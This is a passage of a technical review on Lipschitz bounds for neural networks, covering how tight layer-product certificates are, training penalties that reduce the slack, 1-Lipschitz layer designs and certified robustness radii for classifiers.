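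For three tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$, with $a=1$, the sensitivity of the first output to the first token is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. The $t^2$ term arises because a small change in the first token shifts the weights in proportion to $t$, and the weights multiply values of size $t$.

Bounding the inputs gives dot-product self-attention a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on their range. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), every existing upper bound for self-attention requires bounded inputs. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with a squared distance and used the same weight matrix for both tokens in each comparison. Their global $\ell_2$ bound for this layer grows with sequence length $N$ like $\sqrt N\log N$.

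A transformer can have a finite global Lipschitz constant even when its attention layers alone have none. Many transformers apply layer normalization to each token before attention. It subtracts the mean of the token's coordinates and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The result has bounded length, so the attention layer receives only bounded inputs and the network has a finite global constant. However, the product of the layer constants is still too large to be useful. Normalization has constant $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, because it magnifies small changes to a token whose coordinates are almost equal. With PyTorch's default $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, this is about 316. In a transformer with 12 blocks and two normalizations per block, the normalizations alone would contribute a factor of $316^{24}$, or about $10^{60}$.

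*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that the local Lipschitz constant of a single attention layer grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ with sequence length $n$ on real text and like $\sqrt n$ on inputs designed to be difficult. The second rate matches the paper's worst-case theorem, so no certificate can have a better rate for all inputs in the region. On ordinary text, a certificate with the $\sqrt n$ rate is too large by a factor that grows like $n^{1/4}$, which is about 5.6 for 1,000 tokens if the constants are similar. Over twelve layers, these factors would multiply to about a billion. The $n^{1/4}$ rate held for a randomly initialized layer of the language model GPT-2, but the trained GPT-2 behaved differently.

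The Lipschitz bound for the softmax inside attention is almost tight. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) compares the proven constant of 1/2 with output changes on attention scores from language models. On one question-answering dataset, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, so the gap ratio for softmax alone is at most 1.001.

The most recent measurements on a complete language model are of sensitivity at actual inputs. In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient of the prediction loss of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, with respect to the vector that represents each input token. Nearly all tokens had gradient norms below 0.02, but a few outliers had much higher norms. Apart from the jumps these outliers caused, the largest norm settled as they added more text. Storing the weights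 with only 3 bits each, to save memory, noticeably raised the gradients.

Xu and colleagues write down the layer product as an upper bound, but they compute only the gradients. Even with a finite certificate for the model's scores, dividing it by these gradients would not give a gap ratio, because they are gradients of the loss, not of the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores goes to zero as the model becomes certain of the correct next token, so the loss can be almost flat at an input where the scores are very sensitive.

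## Training experiments that penalize a Lipschitz bound

For a ResNet-50 trained without Lipschitz control, the layer-product bound exceeded the largest sensitivity found by 40 orders of magnitude. Training does not penalize this gap unless the loss includes the bound. Two research groups added the bound to the loss, then measured upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the trained networks. In the Euclidean norm, the upper bounds were 1.0 to about 2.1 times the lower bounds.

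### Globally robust networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output to a classifier, written $\bot$, which means "no guaranteed answer". Let $y_i$ be the score of class $i$, $j$ the class with the top score, and $\varepsilon$ the distance within which the answer must not change. The score of the extra output is

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\,\big(y_i+\varepsilon K_{ij}\big),$$

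where $K_{ij}$ is a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the margin $y_j-y_i$. If $y_j$ is larger than $y_\bot$, no change to the input shorter than $\varepsilon$ can let another class overtake $j$. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and treats $\bot$ as a class that is never correct.

Suppose two classes have scores 5 and 3, the first class is correct, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If $K_{ij}=4$, the extra score is $3+0.3\cdot 4=4.2$ and the network gives a guaranteed answer. If $K_{ij}=8$, the extra score is $3+0.3\cdot 8=5.4$ and the network abstains. The loss is 0.46 in the first case and 0.97 in the second, compared with 0.13 without the extra output. Training can lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing the bound, which includes removing the bound's slack.

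The derivative of the loss with respect to $K_{ij}$ is $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the network assigns to $\bot$, so the loss does little to lower the bound once the network certifies its training images by a wide margin. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten also multiplies every score and every $K_{ij}$ by ten. In the example, this lowers the loss from 0.46 to about 0.0003 in the first case, where the network gives a guaranteed answer, and raises it from 0.97 to about 4 in the second, where the network abstains. The rule therefore limits the bound relative to the margins, not its absolute size. According to *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023), rescaling the scores by a fixed factor does not give this kind of loss control over slack, the term in margin classifier theory for how far training points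 may fall short of the required margin.

Leino and colleagues compute the bound as a product of per-layer bounds. During training, they save time by starting each power iteration from the previous result, which may give a value slightly too low to be a certificate. After training, they run the iteration to convergence. They find the lower bounds by optimization, both over the whole input space and within the $\varepsilon$-ball around each test image.

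| Dataset | Layer product | Global lower bound | Gap ratio | Mean local lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Networks from standard training had layer products several orders of magnitude larger than those of the globally robust networks, and Leino and colleagues report that their lower bounds may lie orders of magnitude further below these products. But the networks also differed in their activation functions, so the effect of the loss alone is unknown. The standard networks used ReLU, while the globally robust ones used MinMax, which sorts neurons in pairs and preserves the size of a small change in its input.

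The gap ratio rises from MNIST to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs with many classes. Tiny-ImageNet images have far more input values than MNIST digits, which may make the certificate looser or the search less effective.

On CIFAR-10, the network classified 77.0 percent of the test images correctly and certified 58.4 percent as correct and robust at $\varepsilon=36/255$. Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant with the lower bound would raise the certified share to about 64 percent. The true constant is at least the lower bound, so a perfect global certificate could not certify more than this for the same network. Under an attack that searched for harmful changes, the network still classified 69.2 percent of the images correctly. Slack in the global bound therefore explains at most about half of the difference between certified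 and attacked accuracy. The rest comes from using one constant for every image or from attacks that miss harmful changes.

Penalizing the bound lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine points on CIFAR-10, where standard training reached 85.7 percent, but by only 0.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet, from 35.9 to 35.5 percent. On MNIST, the drop was 0.2 points at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and two points at $\varepsilon=1.58$.

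### A direct penalty on the layer product

Kuang and colleagues penalize the bound regardless of the margins. They minimize the cross-entropy plus $\lambda K$, where $K$ is the layer-product bound and $\lambda$ sets the penalty strength. Their paper has two versions with different experiments. The first, *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (March 2026), reports gap ratios.

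The networks use an activation function that turns each pre-activation $x$ into two outputs, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. Their slopes, $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, have squares that sum to 1, so a small change in $x$ moves the pair of outputs by an equal distance whatever the value of $x$. This rules out dead neurons. The pair can also replace biases, because a shifted sine is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine.

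On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of width 128 for 80 passes through the data. They averaged over several random starting points and used the secant search for the lower bound.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Layer product | Secant search | Gap ratio | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 | 1.70% |
| 0.01 | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 1.41% |

With the penalty, the true Lipschitz constant lies between 5.18 and 5.69, so the certificate that takes the least compute is at most 10 percent too high. The test error also fell. On the Iris flower dataset, which has four inputs, the gap ratio fell from 1.69 to 1.00, so both bounds equal the true constant to the precision given.

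Most of the fall in the MNIST bound came from the function becoming less sensitive. The true constant was at least 58.99 before and at most 5.69 after, so it fell by a factor of at least 10.4. The certified bound fell by a factor of 32.9, so reduced slack accounts for at most a factor of 3.2. Shrinking the last layer's weights alone could not have reduced the slack, because it lowers the upper and lower bounds by the same factor.

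An almost exact bound on the global constant still gives loose robustness guarantees. For each distance, Kuang and colleagues report the share of test images that the network misclassifies or cannot certify, and the share that it gets wrong under attack.

| Distance | Uncertified, no penalty | Wrong under attack, no penalty | Uncertified, penalty | Wrong under attack, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
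| 1/2 | 100% | 13.0% | 31.6% | 4.9% |
| 1/4 | 100% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 1/8 | 100% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| 1/16 | 90.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

With the penalty, using the exact Lipschitz constant would lengthen each guaranteed distance by at most 10 percent, too little to explain the difference between 31.6 and 4.9 percent. Leino and colleagues found the same difference between global and local sensitivity, with an average local lower bound only 6 to 35 percent of the global upper bound.

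### Why singular values bunch together

The penalty depends on each weight matrix only through its largest singular value. The derivative of $\|W\|_2$ with respect to $W$ is $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are the output and input directions of greatest stretch. A gradient step on the penalty lowers the largest singular value and does not change the others. Gradient steps on the classification loss can raise the smaller singular values up to the largest one without increasing the penalty.

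A two-layer network without activation functions shows how this removes slack. Take

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{bmatrix}.$$

The network multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2, but the layer product is 4. Lowering the second diagonal entry of $W_1$ from 2 to 1 and raising that of $W_2$ from 1/4 to 1/2 leaves the function unchanged. Both singular values of $W_1$ are then 1, and the layer product is 2, equal to the Lipschitz constant.

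Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern in their MNIST networks, where the penalty pushed the singular values of each weight matrix towards the largest one. When they penalized bounds for other norms, the corresponding quantities also clustered, namely the sums of absolute values in each row for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and in each column for the $\ell_1$ norm.

For one hidden layer of cosine and sine neurons, a short calculation connects bunching to the gap ratio. Consider a network with a single output,

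$$f(x)=\sum_i \big(A_i\cos z_i+B_i\sin z_i\big),\qquad z=Wx .$$

Its gradient is $W^\top g$, where $g_i=-A_i\sin z_i+B_i\cos z_i$. The largest value of $g_i$ is $a_i=\sqrt{A_i^2+B_i^2}$. If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, some input puts every $z_i$ at its best value at once, so the gradient there is $W^\top a$. Its norm is at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|a\|$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The layer product is $\|W\|_2\,\|a\|$. Therefore

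$$\frac{K}{L(f)}\le\frac{\|W\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}(W)} ,$$

and the right-hand side is the condition number of $W$. If all the singular values of $W$ lie within 10 percent of the largest, the layer product is at most about 11 percent too high.

The argument does not extend to deeper networks. A later weight matrix has twice as many columns as neurons before it, so it maps some directions to zero, and the activation functions may send the most important changes into those directions. Equal nonzero singular values don't rule out this misalignment, but they reduce how much it loosens the bound. The measured ratio of 1.10 is evidence that it loosened the bound only slightly in these networks with two hidden layers.

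### ReLU and other activation functions

Kuang and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with other activation functions and the same penalty strength. One of these, CReLU, outputs both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose squared slopes add up to 1. Another outputs $\tanh x$, $1/\cosh x$ and $\log\cosh x$, whose squared slopes also add up to 1.

| Activation | Layer product | Secant search | Gap ratio | Training loss | Test accuracy |
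|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 5.66 | 5.15 | 1.10 | 0.0208 | 98.60% |
| Three outputs | 5.24 | 4.78 | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 98.73% |
| CReLU | 5.49 | 4.60 | 1.19 | 0.0203 | 98.51% |
| Absolute value | 5.00 | 4.91 | 1.02 | 0.0173 | 98.34% |
| ReLU | 6.37 | 5.88 | 1.08 | 0.0284 | 98.25% |

They conclude that ReLU is not suited to the layer-product bound, because it gave the highest upper and lower bounds. However, ReLU had a better gap ratio than cosine and sine, and CReLU had the worst. The penalty made the bound nearly exact even for ReLU. ReLU's drawback in this table is that its networks were more sensitive and fitted the training data less well.

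One reason may be that some functions have no ReLU network with a tight layer product. Take any network with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and one output that computes $c\,|x|$ with $c>0$. Let $w_i$ be the input weights and $v_i$ the output weights. Far to the right only neurons with positive $w_i$ are on, so their products $v_iw_i$ sum to $c$. Far to the left the products of the other neurons sum to $-c$. Hence

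$$2c\le\sum_i|v_iw_i|\le\|v\|\,\|w\| ,$$

and the layer product is at least twice the true constant, whatever the width and the biases. No penalty can tighten the bound for this function, so training has to choose a flatter function or a different network. A single neuron with the absolute value as its activation function computes $c\,|x|$ with a layer product of exactly $c$.

### Other norms and other penalties

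The penalty also made the bound much tighter in other norms, but the bound stayed two to three times the lower bound. For networks with absolute-value activations, the gap ratio fell from 83 to 3.4 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and from 65 to 2.2 in the $\ell_1$ norm. Networks with two other activation functions ended at 3.3 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2.2 in $\ell_1$, after starting at 120 and 151. The $\ell_\infty$ layer product fell from about 20,600 to 152.

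The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances have kinks, which may make the secant search less effective, so these larger ratios do not prove that the certificates are looser than in the Euclidean norm. Both norms need less computation than the Euclidean norm because they require only sums of absolute values, and the gradient of the penalized loss took a quarter to a fifth of the time.

Kuang and colleagues also lowered the gap ratio with two penalties that do not contain the bound, one on the sum of the layers' norms instead of their product and one on the squared weights.

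| Penalty | Layer product | Secant search | Gap ratio | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 0.021 | 98.59% |
| Sum of norms | 11.19 | 9.21 | 1.22 | 0.0085 | 98.51% |
| Squared weights | 35.97 | 18.10 | 1.99 | 0.0039 | 98.42% |

The gradients of the sum and the product of the layers' norms point in nearly the same direction. The sum's gradient weights each layer's norm equally, while the product's gradient weights it by $K/\|W_k\|_2$. If all the layers have equal norms, the two gradients differ only by a common factor. Kuang and colleagues accept that a different penalty strength could produce a difference as large as the one that remains.

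Penalizing squared weights is a less direct way to get a tight bound. In a two-layer network without activation functions, the factorization with the smallest sum of squared weights has an exact layer product. It gives both layers the square roots of the overall map's singular values, in matching directions. With activation functions between the layers, the penalty still grows with every singular value, so it does not push the smaller ones up towards the largest. A variant designed to improve the conditioning of the matrices gave a ratio of 1.95, hardly better, and changed the singular values only modestly.

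The three penalties were not equally strong, however. Training loss was about five times as high with the penalty on the product as with the penalty on squared weights. A stronger penalty on squared weights might have tightened the bound further, and a weaker penalty on the product might have made it looser. A fair comparison would plot each method's gap ratio against its training loss.

### Training to a fixed bound

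The second version of *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* compares training losses at a fixed certified bound. It reports no lower bounds, so none of the gap ratios above carry over. It still claims that the layer product becomes tight when penalized, citing the theorem on linear networks and the measurements of Leino and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues now explain those measurements by the same pressure on the bound.

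Every 200 training steps, the method multiplies the strength of the penalty by $K/L^*$, the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty grows when the bound is above the target and shrinks when it is below. The cosine and sine neurons also gain trainable scales that change the function without changing the bound. Kuang and colleagues call this design Quadrature-EMM, and ReLU-EMM applies the same training method to a ReLU network. They compare both with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL, four ReLU designs whose layers meet the target whatever their weights.

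The table gives the training cross-entropy on MNIST for four of the ten targets.

| $L^*$ | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU-EMM | Quadrature-EMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
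| 46.4 | $8.0\times10^{-7}$ | $8.3\times10^{-5}$ | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | $6.7\times10^{-6}$ | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

Quadrature-EMM had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets and CPL at the three smallest. At $L^*=100$, Quadrature-EMM's loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's. When a classifier is confidently right, its cross-entropy is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin of the correct class, so this difference in loss means a margin only about 0.9 larger, on top of roughly 18. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for every method at every target.

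The averages for the two EMM methods cover only the training steps at which the bound met the target, so they do not describe a single finished network. One final network, trained with Quadrature-EMM at a target of 77.43, had a slightly higher bound of 77.60.

A lower loss at the same certified bound suggests that a network uses more of the sensitivity the bound allows, but it does not measure the gap ratio, because the networks also differ in what they can represent and how easily they train. The autoencoder experiment by Kuang and colleagues shows how much training matters. An autoencoder compresses each image to $d$ numbers and reconstructs it, and they limited its certified constant to 1 in a norm that it learns. Principal component analysis, the best linear method, also has a constant of exactly 1. Quadrature-EMM had 12 to 24 percent lower reconstruction error than principal component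 analysis, but ReLU-EMM did worse than principal component analysis at every size except the smallest.

Slack in the layer product cannot explain the result for ReLU-EMM. A ReLU network with large enough biases keeps all its neurons on for every image, so suitable weights can make it reproduce the linear method exactly with a layer product of 1. Training failed to find that network or a better one.

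### Penalties on LipSDP

In the 2020 paper where they disproved LipSDP-Network, Pauli and colleagues also proposed using the valid form of LipSDP in training. For fixed neuron weights $T$, the LipSDP matrix condition is jointly convex in the network's weight matrices and the squared bound $\rho$. If $T$ also varies, the product $TW_1$ makes the condition nonconvex. Their procedure alternates between gradient steps on the training loss and a semidefinite program that controls the bound.

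For a given ReLU network, the LipSDP bound lies between the true constant and the layer product. Once a penalty on the layer product has brought the gap ratio down to 1.08, LipSDP can lower the certificate by at most 8 percent, so solving a semidefinite program inside the training loop is hard to justify for such a network. LipSDP may still help during training, because a limit on its bound allows some networks that the same limit on the layer product would exclude. For example, the absolute-value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and LipSDP certifies it exactly for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. If the layer product is limited to 1, such a network can compute at most $|x|/2$.

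The training losses reported by Kuang and colleagues are consistent with this. Sandwich covers the networks that satisfy the LipSDP condition, while ReLU-EMM networks must satisfy the layer-product bound. At $L^*=10$, the loss of ReLU-EMM was 7.5 times that of Sandwich, which corresponds to a margin of about 5.7 instead of 7.7. The advantage of Sandwich shrank as the target grew, and ReLU-EMM had the lower loss at targets of about 60 and above. The two methods also train differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

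The first version of their paper concluded from a related test that the semidefinite constraint is more restrictive than the layer-product limit. Both networks in the test had to meet the same certified constant, fixed in advance. Sandwich reached a test accuracy of 97.78 percent, while a network that met the limit through its layer product reached 98.46 percent. But Sandwich used ReLU, and the other network used the absolute value as its activation function. Every ReLU network that meets the layer-product limit also meets the semidefinite one, so the difference must come from the activation function or from how well each method trains.

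### Penalties on local bounds

Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, a loss based on a global bound need not restrict the network more than one based on a local bound, even though the global bound has to cover the steepest point anywhere. Suppose that local constants certify every point in a finite set within a distance $\varepsilon$. Points with different labels are then more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the space is divided into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one of the points, let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest border between cells with different labels, with a sign that indicates the class. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is 1, and every point in the set is more than $\varepsilon$ from such a border, so the global constant of $g$ certifies all of them. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a network close to $g$, or that the layer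 product of that network would be tight.

The global bound also did well in experiments that compared it with BCP, a 2020 method by Lee, Lee and Park that trains networks using local bounds.

| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=36/255$ | Global bound (Leino and colleagues) | Local bound (BCP) |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 77.0% | 65.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Training time per epoch | 6.9 s | 47.5 s |
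| Training memory per image | 3.6 MB | 12.7 MB |
| Time to certify the test set | 0.4 s | 5.8 s |

A local bound needs a separate calculation for every image, which accounts for much of the extra time and memory. BCP used ReLU and the global method used MinMax, but Leino and colleagues report that their method also matched or beat BCP when both used ReLU. They expect that a tighter local bound, applied after training, could certify more images on their networks.

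In 2021, Yujia Huang and co-authors proposed a local bound that takes less computation. Their method finds neurons whose outputs are constant within the ball around an image and deletes the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices before computing the norms, which cannot increase the product. They reported higher certified accuracy than methods that used the global bound alone. This is consistent with the theorem of Leino and colleagues, which concerns the best network that exists rather than the one training finds. A local penalty also does not push training to remove slack far from the training data, so its success is weak evidence of how tight the global bound becomes.

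### Limits of the evidence

The Euclidean gap ratios near 1 come from two groups. Only one of them, Kuang and colleagues, compared networks with and without the penalty while keeping the activation function fixed. They used Iris and MNIST, two small and easy datasets, and tested only two penalty settings, 0 and 0.01, so their comparison does not show how the gap ratio changes as the penalty increases.

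Leino and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2018, in which Huster and co-authors penalized the weight norms of a two-layer network and got subpar results on MNIST. Leino and colleagues attribute their own better results to an appropriate loss, but they also changed the activation function.

A less sensitive function may also be easier to bound. With small enough weights, a network of cosine and sine neurons is nearly linear over the range of its inputs, which leaves misalignment as the main source of looseness in the bound. The penalty could therefore produce a tight bound partly by keeping the network close to linear. Test error on MNIST still fell. On CIFAR-10, where Leino and colleagues lost almost nine points of accuracy, a tight bound may require giving up parts of the function that the classifier needs.

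None of the experiments varies depth while holding the dataset and training method fixed. On MNIST, the gap ratio of 1.10 with two activation layers is equivalent to a factor of about 1.05 per layer. The CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its ratio of 1.4 also gives about 1.05 per activation layer. At that rate, the certificate for a network with 49 activation layers would be about 11 times the lower bound. This is far below the $10^{40}$ of an unpenalized ResNet-50, but it is extrapolated from two small networks.

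## Networks built to satisfy a Lipschitz bound: certified and attacked accuracy

The penalties in the previous section lower a network's certified bound during training but do not fix it in advance. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified bound of 1 whatever values its weights take, because no layer can increase the size of a change in its input. Multiplying the output by $L$ gives a network with bound $L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. This bound takes almost no computation to certify, but it may still be higher than the trained network's actual sensitivity.

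### How the layers guarantee a bound

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. An ordinary gradient step would destroy this property. Designers therefore train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and convert it to an orthogonal one each time they use it. One conversion is the Cayley transform,

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^\top .$$

For a 2 by 2 matrix $A$ with $-t$ and $t$ off the diagonal, $Q$ is a rotation by an angle of $2\arctan t$. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the reflection $I-2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$, where $\theta$ has fewer columns than rows. For convolutions, a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency, and the same formulas apply to each.

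AOL, short for almost-orthogonal layer, avoids matrix inverses. It divides each column of a free matrix $V$ by the square root of

$$D_{ii}=\sum_j |V^\top V|_{ij} .$$

Each diagonal entry of $D-V^\top V$ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Therefore $V^\top V\preceq D$, and the rescaled matrix $W=VD^{-1/2}$ never lengthens a vector, but it can greatly shorten some vectors. For example, if $V$ has rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, the singular values of $W$ are 1 and 0.41.

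CPL and SLL include the activation function in the layer and add the input back to the result. The CPL layer is

$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

Its Jacobian is $I-2W^\top SW/\|W\|_2^2$, where $S$ holds the activation function's slopes. The subtracted matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. SLL replaces the single number $\|W\|_2^2$ with a diagonal matrix like AOL's, which has one entry per neuron.

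The Sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, places the activation function between two matrices:

$$h(x)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I .$$

$\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales, which cancel in the Jacobian $2A^\top SB$. To see that this Jacobian has norm at most 1, take unit vectors $u$ and $v$ and set $p=Au$ and $q=Bv$. For each neuron, $2s_ip_iq_i\le\frac12(p_i+q_i)^2$, so

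$$2u^\top A^\top SBv\le\tfrac12\|Au+Bv\|^2\le\tfrac12\big(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\big)=1 .$$

The last inequality holds because the matrix $[A \; B]$ has orthonormal rows. Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a given bound exactly when one can write it with Sandwich layers. One can therefore train over all such networks without solving a semidefinite program.

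### Why ReLU loses gradient norm and sorting keeps it

Many 1-Lipschitz networks keep every weight matrix at norm 1 and use an ordinary activation function between them. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that this restricts the functions a network can compute. If the weight matrices have norm at most 1, the activation functions are increasing with slope at most 1, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear.

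The reason is that backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, at each step multiplying a vector by the activation slopes and then by a transposed weight matrix. Neither operation can lengthen the vector, so its final length is 1 only if no step shortens it. A ReLU neuron that is off sets its entry to zero, so the vector keeps its full length only if every neuron that affects the output is on. If that holds at every input, the network applies the same linear map everywhere.

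Anil and colleagues propose the sorting activation function GroupSort instead. It only reorders numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the gradient's length. For example, a network with groups of two can compute $|x|$ using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer, with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, produces $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting in descending order gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a second layer with the same weights returns $|x|$. With ReLU in place of sorting, the same limit on the norms allows at most $|x|/2$ (see the previous section).

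Anil and colleagues tested this on cone-shaped functions whose slope is 1 almost everywhere. They scored each network with an objective that reaches 1 for a perfect fit. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.46, networks that sort activations in pairs scored 0.72, and networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00. They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, but their proof requires a limit on the row sums of the weight matrices. They left open whether the result holds when the limit is on the largest singular value, the case that matters for $\ell_2$ certificates.

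ReLU networks can also avoid the restriction if their layers add the input back to the output. A CPL layer with one input, weight 1 and no bias computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which has slope 1 for negative $x$ and −1 for positive $x$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region.

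### Certified bounds and attained sensitivities

Wang and Manchester made the clearest direct measurement by training networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters to fit a square wave on the interval from −2 to 2. The target jumps between 0 and 1, so training pushes the slope at each jump as high as the certified bound allows. They searched for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. This search is easy with a single input, so most of the gap between the certified bound and the largest ratio found probably comes from the certificate rather than the search. The table converts their percentages to gap ratios.

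| Layer type | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1.30 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Orthogonal | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| SLL | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Sandwich | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

Each AOL and orthogonal layer reached at least 99 percent of its own bound, so the slack arises between layers. These networks use ReLU, which can reduce the gradient norm, and this may explain the slack. An orthogonal ReLU network reaches its full bound only where every neuron that matters is on. The slope is the same, including its sign, wherever this happens, so the network cannot reach the full bound on both the rising and falling parts of the square wave. Sandwich layers avoid much of this slack because they certify neighbouring weights together. The Sandwich network with a certified bound of 1 had weight matrices whose norms multiplied to about 65.9.

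Anil and colleagues made the same comparison on MNIST digit classifiers. They trained ReLU and GroupSort networks with orthogonal weights and a certified bound of 10, then computed the Jacobian norm at the training images. The largest norm was about 8 for the ReLU networks, which gives a gap ratio of about 1.25, and closer to 10 for the GroupSort networks. The ReLU networks also became more linear as the bound tightened. Without a constraint, almost no neuron was active on more than 40 percent of the images, while under the tightest constraint about 10 percent of the neurons were active on all of them.

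These ratios, which cover small networks, are close to those that Leino et al. and Kuang et al. found with penalties. Most work on larger 1-Lipschitz classifiers instead reports certified accuracy and attacked accuracy. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every change within a stated distance. *Attacked accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has searched within that distance for a change that causes an error.

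### The certified radius

The first section stated the distance within which a classifier's answer cannot change. To derive it, let $F$ be the function from the input to the list of scores, with certified $\ell_2$ bound $L$. Suppose that class $y$ has the highest score at $x$, and let $M$ be its lead over the runner-up. The difference between the scores of $y$ and another class $j$ is the inner product of $F(x)$ with a vector that has a 1 in position $y$, a −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$. If the input moves by $\delta$, the list of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the difference changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The answer therefore cannot change while

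$$\|\delta\|_2<r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

In other norms the factor $\sqrt2$ changes. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, two scores can each move by $L\|\delta\|$ in opposite directions, so the factor is 2. Anil and colleagues give a weaker condition for this norm, $M>L\varepsilon/2$ for a distance of $\varepsilon$, but it fails for the two scores $x$ and $-x$. There $L=1$ and the margin at $x=1$ is 2, so the condition would guarantee the answer for any distance below 4, but the answer changes at $x=0$, a distance of 1 away.

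Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 gives the correct class a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. This is an average fall of 146 per unit of distance, so the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores is at least $146/\sqrt2$, or about 103. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 fails, although this radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, about one-thirtieth of the ResNet-56's.

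### Why the two accuracies measure the gap only indirectly

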